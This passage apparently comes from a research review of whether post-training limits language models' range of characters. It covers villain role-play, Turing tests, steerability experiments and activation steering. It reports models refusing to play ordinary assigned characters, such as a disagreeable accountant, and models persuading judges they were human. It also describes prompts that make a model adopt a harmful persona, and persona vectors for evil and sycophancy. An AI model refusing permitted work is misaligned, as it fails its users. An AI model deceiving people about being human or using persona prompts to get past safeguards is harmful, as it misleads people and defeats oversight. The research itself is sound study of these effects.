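| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

The characters moved closer together as their profiles grew, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call persona manifold collapse. The collapse was much larger in the post-trained models, and the researchers conclude that alignment amplifies it.

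The distances themselves, however, suggest that post-training mostly increased the separation between simple characters, and that this increase largely disappeared as the profiles became richer. With only age and gender, the post-trained models' characters were much further apart than the base models'. With all five attributes, the distances were about the same, though two of the three post-trained models still had slightly more separation. This pattern is odd and worth explaining, but it is not evidence that the post-trained models represent detailed characters less distinctly than their base models do.

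Distances between hidden states are also hard to interpret. Post-training can change the scale of a network's hidden states without changing what they represent, so a distance of 6 may mean different things in two models. There is also no human value to compare the distances with. They depend on the layout of the prompt too. In the post-trained 72B Qwen model, characters described in a 12-token table were 9.9 apart on average, while the same attributes in a 15-token description gave 14.6. That difference is large compared with some of the falls listed in the table, although lengthening the description further, to about 2,000 tokens, had no consistent effect.

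The researchers therefore tested behaviour too. They took pairs of human groups that disagreed strongly and checked whether the pairs furthest apart in human data were also furthest apart when the models played them. On political and social questions, the correlation fell after post-training from 0.30 to 0.26 in the 8B Qwen model and from 0.14 to −0.12 in the 72B one. The paper gives the same value, −0.2646, for both Llama models, which may be a copying error. On moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, the correlation fell in all three model pairs, though only slightly for Llama.

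These results suggest some loss, but the base models already performed poorly. Choosing only strongly divided groups also makes a high correlation harder to find, because the groups then differ by similar amounts. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not select groups for disagreement and found much higher correlations. The weak scores here may therefore be due as much to the test as to the models.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

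Post-training seems likely to erode villains, because developers train the Assistant to be honest, kind and helpful. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 800 characters from scenes in novels and divided them equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. Another language model listed where each performance contradicted the profile and rated how severe each contradiction was. The researchers converted these ratings into a score that started at 5 and fell as the contradictions added up.

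The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good people and egoists, so selfishness seems to have lowered scores more than outright malice did. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers, Maeve and Erawan, test each other outside a tower. GLM-4.6, which played villains best, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called her rival a fool and Erawan began shoving, which made the villains aggressive but no longer cunning.

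Among typical villain traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the highest average penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. Yi and colleagues argue that these traits score badly because they conflict with safety training. But loyalty, which safety training doesn't discourage, had a higher average penalty in villains, at 3.74. Even in moral paragons, its penalty of 3.43 exceeded the 3.39 for manipulativeness in villains. Some traits may be hard to portray for other reasons, or easy for the judge to find fault with.

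The ranking of models also doesn't show clearly whether strong safety training makes models worse at playing villains. Claude models did worse in these roles than their general chat rankings would suggest, which fits that explanation. But Qwen3-max scored lowest, and the researchers didn't measure how much safety training any model had received.

They intended the actor framing to separate inability from refusal. It probably reduced refusals, but they don't report how many remained. A model can also hold back without openly refusing, by writing a milder villain. They tested no base models, so they can't rule out that villains are harder for any model to write. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in their full collection. The study shows that post-trained models play villains less faithfully, but not whether they are unable or unwilling to do better. A recognition test like the one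 Dierking and colleagues use could help separate these explanations.

Models sometimes openly refuse to play assigned characters, including some who are not villains. HER 32B, one of the models in *The Chameleon's Limit*, sometimes declined to play someone with an intellectual disability, citing rules against demeaning portrayals. It also declined to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, partly on the grounds that such a person would be unsuited to the job.

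Other evidence suggests that post-trained models keep much of their ability to play villains. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) traces a large part of the gap between moral and immoral characters to alignment training after SFT, which lowered the probability of words that an immoral character needs. The researchers narrowed the gap considerably by boosting the suppressed traits as the model generated text. Because they did this without retraining the model, its weights must still hold much of what it needs to play a villain.

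Post-trained models can also state a bad character's values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model answered a moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, including a preacher obsessed with purity. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness. GPT-4o had given every survey respondent the Assistant's view of wife-beating, but it could express ugly values when the prompt described a toxic character. These results don't test whether the models can sustain a deception over a whole scene, which is harder than answering a questionnaire in character.

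### What happens when training includes villains

Training a model on villains can improve how it plays them, but may also affect its other behaviour. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue from 95 characters, 21 of them villains, and raised the villains' share of the data in steps from 0% to 50%. As that share rose, the model improved at characters' knowledge, style and negative social behaviour, but its scores fell on multiple-choice safety questions about offensive language and unfair bias.

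This fits the view that training examples are evidence about who the model is supposed to be, even when the data assign the lines to a villain. But the experiment doesn't show whether the training recovered an ability that post-training had suppressed or taught a new one, or prove that playing villains better always makes a model less safe. Tang and colleagues then trained the model to predict, before it replied, how much safety and how much fidelity a situation called for. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the average role-play score from 0.59 to 0.62 and the average safety score from 0.55 to 0.59. With extra training on risky combinations of villain and question, the scores reached 0.63 and 0.65. A model can apparently learn, at least to a modest degree, when playing a villain is appropriate.

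### Passing as human

The most striking success for assigned characters comes from a Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decide which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games played by students and online workers. All the language models were instructed to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, the prompt also described a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

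Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play the character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing. Post-training had clearly not restricted these models to the Assistant's voice, since a description of someone else was enough to make them far more convincing as humans.

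However, the test is much weaker evidence about range. The researchers chose this character because it did best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. The judges had never met such a person and only had to decide whether the speaker was human. Kang and colleagues also object that if GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable from people, judges would pick it half the time. The judges picked it 73% of the time, so they could tell the two apart but mislabelled them. A model can achieve this by always giving the most typically human reply, while real people sometimes say odd things and are taken for the machine. The objection is right about variety, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that GPT-4.5 could drop the Assistant's voice when told to.

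Playing a particular person for people who know them is much harder. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two participants and guessed which was the researcher. They chose the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the researcher over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the system may have been as convincing as the researcher, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

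Larger studies have had less favorable results. Wellyanto and colleagues describe work by Peng and colleagues, who built an imitation of each person from more than 500 of that person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the imitations' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's, and were only modestly better than those of a model with no information about the individual. In another test Wellyanto and colleagues describe, current methods failed to fool people who knew the person being imitated, but did far better with strangers.

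Newer models still have recognisable voices when they write as themselves. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The researchers didn't ask these models to write as assigned characters. Running the same test on a thousand assigned characters, such as farmers, pensioners and villains, would show how much of the company's voice remains in their writing.

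## Experiments that train a model toward one side

Comparing a released model with its base can show that post-training made the model worse at playing other people, but not which part of post-training was responsible, because the two models differ in many ways. A controlled experiment starts from one set of weights, trains copies towards opposite views on the same questions, and tests each copy throughout training.

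### Steerability before and after ordinary post-training

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares released models about as thoroughly as such a comparison allows. It distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples can cue a task the model can already do, such as translation, or supply information it couldn't have known, such as how a particular person answers surveys. The second use requires the model to adjust its expectations to the evidence, an ability the paper calls in-context steerability.

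They tested it with more than 90 tasks. In one, the model sees up to 21 of a person's World Values Survey answers and predicts the next. They compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept the best result. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

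Accuracy often fell only slightly. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy went from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the reported losses imply that the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. When the post-trained model was wrong, it assigned far too much probability to its answer.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: expectations too strong for examples to outweigh, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. Comparing released models can't separate these causes, because developers don't vary them one at a time.

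### The set-up

Dierking and colleagues tested the narrower idea that training a model towards one view makes it worse at taking the opposite one. Their questions come from *CDEval* (2023), a benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions on opposite sides of one of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures.

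| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question those in charge | Defer to them |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave things open | Settle things in advance |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and success |
| Long-term orientation | Honour tradition and present duties | Work for future rewards |
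| Indulgence | Hold back | Enjoy life |

For example, one question is about planning a trip, and the options are to fix the itinerary before leaving or to keep it loose and decide along the way.

For each model, the researchers ran the training twelve times, once towards each side of each dimension. They applied SFT to Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and a form of RLHF to Llama 3.1. In SFT, the answer to imitate was always the one on the chosen side. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest, and used these 1,536 questions for three tests:

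- The default test names no side and records how often the model picks the trained one.
- The steering test states a principle, such as being comfortable with ambiguity, and orders the model to follow it without exception.
- The recognition test states a principle and asks which option fits it better, adding that the model's own preference doesn't matter.

To pass a steering or recognition question, the model has to answer correctly for both opposing principles. A model that guessed at random would pass a quarter of the time, and one that always gave the same answer would never pass.

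### The default moves first

The table averages Llama 3.1's results over the twelve SFT runs. The last column shows the effect of a further round of training on recognition questions. In the free-text rows, the model answered in its own words and another model rated the view in each answer. A score of 4 means balanced, and 7 means entirely on the trained side (for the default) or the requested side (for steering).

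| Test | Start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, told to take the untrained side | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

The default shifted before most of the drop in steerability. In free text, the first 48 of more than 1,300 updates produced about three quarters of the eventual shift in the default, but less than a third of the eventual drop in steering towards the untrained side. The difference was clearer with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, where the default collapsed almost completely at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest strength and fell below 25% at the strongest. Developers can therefore give a model a narrow default without making it much less steerable if they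 train it gently.

Llama's multiple-choice answers are the exception, since steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 updates. By update 1,314 it was 0.7%, and the model almost always chose the trained option, whatever the instruction. Yet free-text answers from the same weights still leaned towards the requested side, with an average of 4.89. Told to favour flexibility, such a model might choose a fixed itinerary in a multiple-choice question but argue, rather weakly, for a flexible one in free text.

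Much of the multiple-choice loss therefore seems to be a habit of choosing one kind of option. Memorising particular questions doesn't explain it, because the results were almost the same for work and family, which the training never covered. Three of the twelve runs left almost no probability on the answer letters, but reading answers from the letters doesn't explain the loss either, because steerability was no higher than 0.9% in the six runs that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability.

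### Divided raters and a narrow penalty

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues tested a less one-sided signal by training reward models on simulated raters who agreed unanimously, split 75/25 or split 55/45. At the strongest reward pressure, the trained side became the default on 92%, 93% and 70% of questions respectively. The 75/25 split produced as much collapse as unanimity because its reward models scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, even though the minority's side had won a quarter of the training comparisons. The gap between the two sides' rewards was smaller than with unanimous raters, but enough reward pressure amplified it, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

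Steerability in free text followed the formula less closely. It fell as training went on, and models under weak reward pressure became less steerable than those under strong pressure (4.31 at $\beta = 10$ and 5.38 at $\beta = 1000$). This is surprising because a low $\beta$ should keep the model close to where it started. But the KL penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two options, so it didn't prevent the total probability of the two answer letters from falling. At $\beta = 10$, that total fell from over 90% at the start to 13% in the final models.

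### Can't or won't

Dierking and colleagues use the recognition test to distinguish inability from refusal when steering fails. Most of the failures look like inability, because recognition often declined at about the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where the model failed to recognise the right answer. On a smaller group of questions, the model recognised the right answer but didn't give it, which looks more like a refusal to follow the instruction.

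At the end of SFT, this overlap is weak evidence, because the model failed both tests on nearly 90% of questions. The decline of both scores during training is better evidence, but it could have happened without the model losing the other side's view. A model that had forgotten which option fits which principle and guessed would pass a quarter of the recognition questions. Llama passed only 11%, which suggests that it often gave the same answer for two opposite principles. It may have been answering with its trained preference even though the prompt told it not to, which would lower its scores on both tests.

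A second experiment also weakens the case for a link between steerability and recognition. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT runs with Pew survey questions on which two groups have opposing majorities, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The low starting scores make this a poor test of whether training erodes these abilities, but the results show that steerability can fall without recognition falling too.

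### Bringing steerability back

If recognition and steering depend on the same ability, repairing one should repair the other. The researchers trained the collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, both scores were above 90% on held-out questions. Free-text steering also recovered, even though the training included no instruction to take a side. The default mostly stayed where SFT had put it, but it fell to 35% in the run trained to favour tradition and present duties.

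Developers may therefore be able to restore steerability with little effort while keeping the default they want. It is less clear that the lost ability had survived the one-sided training. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice at one may simply transfer to the other. Both scores also ended higher than they were before any one-sided training, so the model must have learned something new. This is clearer on the Pew questions, where the starting model recognised the right answer on only 13% of political questions and 14% of religious ones, and recognition training raised these figures to 64% and 78%. The model probably already knew a good deal about what conservatives think, and may have learned to read the description of the group and use it.

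The same uncertainty applies to the training method that *Spectrum Tuning* is named after. The model sees a description of a task followed by many answers from the same person or source, and learns to predict each answer from the earlier ones. Sorensen and colleagues usually applied the method to base models, but also tried it on post-trained ones. They measured average loss on new multiple-choice tasks, where lower is better, and scaled it so that a base model after Spectrum Tuning scores 1.00. Ordinary post-trained models scored 2.62, and the same models scored 1.08 after Spectrum Tuning, so standard post-training had evidently not damaged this ability permanently. But base models without Spectrum Tuning scored 1.19, so the training also did more than restore the base model's original ability.

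### Survival or relearning

A stronger test retrains the model on material that doesn't reveal the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on a new set of people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the early copies and 96% for the last one. No model can work out an invented birthday from other people's birthdays, so the information must have survived in the model.

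Recognition training can't prove survival in this way, because values aren't arbitrary. Anyone who understands comfort with ambiguity can see that it favours the loose itinerary, even if they have never held that view.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report that as their model learned new facts, its recall of some old ones collapsed and then partly returned without any retraining on the old facts. They trace this to a shift that moves the model's internal states for all the facts in the same direction, which happens when the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. The states for the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so undoing the shift makes those facts available again. Lasting loss comes from smaller changes to the internal states for individual facts, which build up slowly.

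In one-sided training, the answers are also concentrated on one side, so a shared shift could explain why Llama failed on almost every question at once, including topics outside its training. A shared shift would also fit the argument in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. But findings about facts may not apply to values, and Dierking and colleagues didn't examine their models' internal states.

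The best evidence that the untrained view survived is that the collapsed models could still argue for it in free text after SFT and before any recovery training, though less firmly than they had before SFT. A little recovery training can also bring the view back in their multiple-choice answers.

### How one-sided ordinary training is

Developers rarely train a model to give one side's answer to every question. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how more typical training data affect four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They asked the models 550 questions on eleven contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

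Early in training, SFT moved the models' stances toward those in its data. Most answers on these topics in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, are neutral. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share nearly reached its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points.

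Preference training on two common datasets then changed the models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, but that understates the effect on climate change, where support rose by 20 to 27 points under two of the three methods. When they deliberately wrote pairs with opposing stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, while RLHF with a KL penalty hardly changed it. *CapTrack* (2026) likewise reports that instruction fine-tuning causes the most drift across a wide range of abilities and behaviours, and that preference training can partly reverse it.

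The one-sided experiments give a stronger signal than most real preference data does. Real SFT data can still push a model consistently in one direction, but that direction may be neutrality. A model trained that way could lose both the farmer's objections and the birdwatcher's enthusiasm. Bhatia and colleagues measured only default behavior, so their results don't show whether such a model could still express those views when asked.

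GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant before these experiments. Dierking and colleagues call their Llama and Gemma models base models, but don't state which released versions they used. They prompted both through chat templates, and Llama followed steering instructions 88% of the time before they trained it, so it may have been an assistant too. If so, the experiments show what further training does to an assistant, and don't measure what its original post-training had already removed. Dierking and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so chance could explain small differences between settings, but it is unlikely to explain a collapse that appeared in all twelve SFT runs.

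A preference for flexible travel plans is also much less than a character. A farmer has a voice, a history and opinions that fit together, and none of these tests measures whether a model keeps them consistent. The closest evidence on whole characters comes from *Open Character Training* (2025), which compares characters trained into the weights with ones described in a prompt. Instructions designed to break the role often returned the prompted characters to a generic helpful assistant, while the trained ones were more resistant. The paper treats this resistance as a strength, but it could amount to steerability loss for a user who wants a different character.

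### Setting the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the training objective so that the default doesn't collapse in the first place. A developer chooses a target $q$, the mix of views that the model's answers should express. If $p$ is the mix they actually express, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

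The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, and the third is a new penalty for straying from the target mix. A smaller $\eta$ makes the new penalty stronger. At the optimum, the share of each view $s$ is a compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and its target:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}.$$

In the earlier example, raters slightly disliked blunt answers, and at $\beta = 50$ the blunt share fell from 30% to about 0.3%. With the new penalty, a target of 30% and $\eta = 1$, the share would be about 28%. The penalty affects only how often each view appears, so the blunt answers could still become milder.

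Estimating the mix for every question would take too many samples, so the researchers' method, stance-distribution matching, pools answers across all the questions that bear on a dimension. One language model selects those questions, and a second rates each answer from 1 to 7. The model being trained earns extra reward for answers whose rating is rarer than in the target distribution and loses reward for answers whose rating is more common.

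Two training runs rewarded one side of one dimension while setting a target mix of answers for another. In the first, the share of default answers on the rewarded side of the achievement dimension rose from 43% to 97%, while answers on power distance moved closer to the target mix, with the KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because fewer answers were neutral.

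If answers are pooled across questions, a model could still meet a balanced target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Neither run included a test of whether the model could still take either side when told to, so we don't know whether a more varied default also preserves that ability.

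## What the model's internal activity shows about other characters

Tests of a model's output often don't show whether post-training suppressed a missing character or removed it. Researchers who have the weights can also examine and change the model's activations (its hidden states). If changing them makes a post-trained model write as a character it otherwise wouldn't, the weights must still hold at least part of that character.

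### Directions, features and steering

At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions and ask how the point moves as the text changes. To study cruelty, for example, a researcher has the model answer the same questions as a cruel character and as a kind one, averages the activations for each, and takes the difference:

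$$v = \bar h_{\text{cruel}} - \bar h_{\text{kind}}.$$

This difference is a direction in the space. If it represents cruelty, activations should lie further along it when the text is cruel. That match could be accidental, so researchers also steer the model. While it writes, they add a multiple of $v$ to its activations at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v.$$

If a positive $c$ makes the text crueller and a negative $c$ makes it kinder, the direction helps cause cruelty rather than just correlating with it.

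Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) called these directions persona vectors and found them for traits including evil and sycophancy. Marks and colleagues note that prompts and training data both shift a model along these vectors, which fits the idea that training selects a character much as a prompt does.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without researchers choosing the traits first. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature, and infer what it represents from the text that activates it most strongly and from the effects of steering with it. The evil vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

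### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and swarm, in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each role, and each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. For each answer, another model judged whether the model being tested had played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or not played it at all.

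For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from a middle layer over all the full portrayals, and separately over the partial ones, provided there were at least ten. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the next such direction, and so on. Accounting for 70% of the variation among role vectors took 4 directions for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama.

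Those numbers are small for so many roles, but they don't mean the models can play only a few characters. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of what distinguishes one bartender from another. In ordinary chat, the components of this space also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text.

The first direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their average activations were 3% of the full range from the most extreme role at the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, these averages were at least 27% of the range from either end.

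Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the full role vectors. This axis is similar but not identical to the first direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer in every model. The first direction probably depends on which roles were included. Without ghosts or bards, the role vectors might have varied mostly along a different direction, and the Assistant might not have been at its extreme.

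### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually play these roles while still calling themselves AI. The researchers combined four prompts for each role with five questions such as "Who are you?", and steered the models away from the Assistant as they answered.

Steering made all three models more likely to drop the Assistant's identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it without steering, but claimed to have been born in São Paulo with steering. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters and Llama took on human and nonhuman characters about equally. The weights must therefore already have contained what the models needed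 to speak as someone else.

The steered characters are less convincing as evidence of a wide range. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to a mystical, theatrical voice whatever the role. Llama's engineer called himself a weaver and described the world as "a grand tapestry", and its planner and moderator talked much the same way. This looks more like a second default voice than a recovered range of characters. Nobody compared the steered economist with real economists either.

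Steering activations in a straight line may be too crude for this purpose. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats about 2,000 characters as points on a curved surface in activation space. Moving along that surface from one character to another produced more coherent intermediate characters than moving in a straight line. Strong steering may therefore produce strange prose partly because it pushes the activations away from those of any character the model learned.

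Models can also move along the Assistant Axis without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant during coding help but drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or asked about the model's own nature. Requests for a particular author's voice had a similar effect. To limit this movement, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. If $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a chosen minimum, the rule is

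$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies towards the Assistant. If this value is 3 and the minimum is 5, the rule adds $2v$ to bring it up to 5. If the value is above 5, the rule changes nothing. The method is called capping because it limits how far the model can move away from the Assistant.

They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with prompts that tell a model to be a harmful character, such as a violent extremist. Across the three models, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the character. Enforcing the minimum cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall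 scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measured how well the models could still play harmless characters, so we don't know whether the minimum narrowed their range.

### The Assistant behind its roles

A role vector may not represent a separate character. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggested that a post-trained model asked to speak as a conservative voter may produce the Assistant's impression of one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found some support for this inside the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B. They compared the features active when the model answered as the Assistant, when it played one of four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story with characters.

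Many of the Assistant's features stayed active when the model played other roles. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including the dog. Another, which represents Gemma as a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of role-play samples, depending on the role. With one exception, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of story samples.

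This difference is partly due to the set-up. In the role-play samples, a user was usually expressing an emotion to the character, and a human janitor might also offer comfort. The story prompts included no one to comfort. It is harder to explain why a janitor should activate a feature for a Google language model. The result is a reason to test a model's range with stories as well as instructions, because a farmer in a story may resemble the Assistant less than a farmer the model plays in conversation.

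Danilov and colleagues also found a feature that was active in 4% of ordinary Assistant samples and 45% of the English teacher samples, but in every story sample and nearly every sample of the other roles. When they suppressed it along with a related feature, the model often stopped speaking as the character and described how it would play the part. The Assistant thus seems to remain present while the model plays a role, and able to take over again. The researchers confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, but they studied only four roles. They also made no comparison with base models, so the findings can't show that post-training put the Assistant's features into these roles.

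### Reading a character and writing one

The most direct evidence about post-training seems to come from Lu and colleagues, who repeated their analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same space as in the post-trained model. The first three directions in the two spaces had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 means identical. The two models' vectors for the same role had a cosine above 0.99.

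However, the researchers recorded the base model's activations as it read answers written by the post-trained model, not as it wrote its own. The similar directions are good evidence that the two networks represent the same differences between those texts, but little evidence of what either can write, since a model may be able to distinguish styles that it can't produce.

The comparison also could not detect a character that post-training had erased, because the post-trained model wrote every text, and roles it played in fewer than ten answers were excluded. If it could no longer write as a sceptical farmer, the base model would have received no text in that role. The figure of 0.99 is also hard to judge without knowing how similar the vectors for two different roles are, since activations often share a large component regardless of the text's subject.

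In another test, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models speak more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already distinguished helpful professionals from other people in the base models. This supports the claim that developers build the Assistant from human characters, but it doesn't show how many other characters remain after post-training.

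Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested transfer in the opposite direction. They had the base version of Olmo 3 7B continue descriptions of a man called Alex, who was evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, and extracted a persona vector for each trait from the model's own text. They repeated this at 17 points during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, though humour developed much later than evil.

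Vectors from the base model still steered the post-trained model towards the same traits. This is better evidence than the reading test that the traits survive post-training, because the vectors came from what the base model wrote and changed what the post-trained model wrote. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only after DPO, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the loss of variety in the same family of models. One stage of post-training may therefore make a model's answers more alike while another makes harmful traits harder to bring out.

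Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training never erases these directions. That seems right for the four traits they tested, though the effects could be modest. In one test, steering with a vector taken from character descriptions raised the average evil score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100. Sarcasm, cruelty and flattery are also common online and shared by many different people, so a model could keep a direction for rudeness but lose the way a particular kind of person, such as a retired farmer, is rude.

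### Features that appear only after post-training

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version too, as Marks and colleagues note, so most of the features they find seem to survive. To look for the exceptions, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models, with one direction per model for each feature. If feature $j$ has directions $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, the score

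$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

is 1 when only the chat model has the feature, 0 when only the base model has it, and 0.5 when both directions are equally long.

The original method for training crosscoders made many features look new when they weren't. It penalised long directions, which could shrink the base model's direction for a concept to zero even when the base model used that concept. Minder and colleagues found that most of the supposedly new features helped to explain the base model's activations. A different training method, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, largely avoided the problem.

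The features that appeared only in the chat model concerned the Assistant's work, such as refusing requests and noticing false statements. One responded strongly to the question "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" About 40% of these features responded mainly to the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Marks and colleagues put the share of chat-only features at under 1%, which fits the view that post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining.

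A small share of features can still have a large effect, and the crosscoder missed much of what had changed. The researchers fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's later layers and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Adding the difference the crosscoder had learned between the two models closed 59% of that gap. Adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder didn't capture closed slightly more. The researchers also couldn't distinguish a new feature from an old one that had begun to respond to different text.

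Features found only in the base model would be the important ones for identifying lost characters. Minder and colleagues left these relatively unexplored, so the figure of under 1% measures only what post-training added.

### How narrow training brings out a villain

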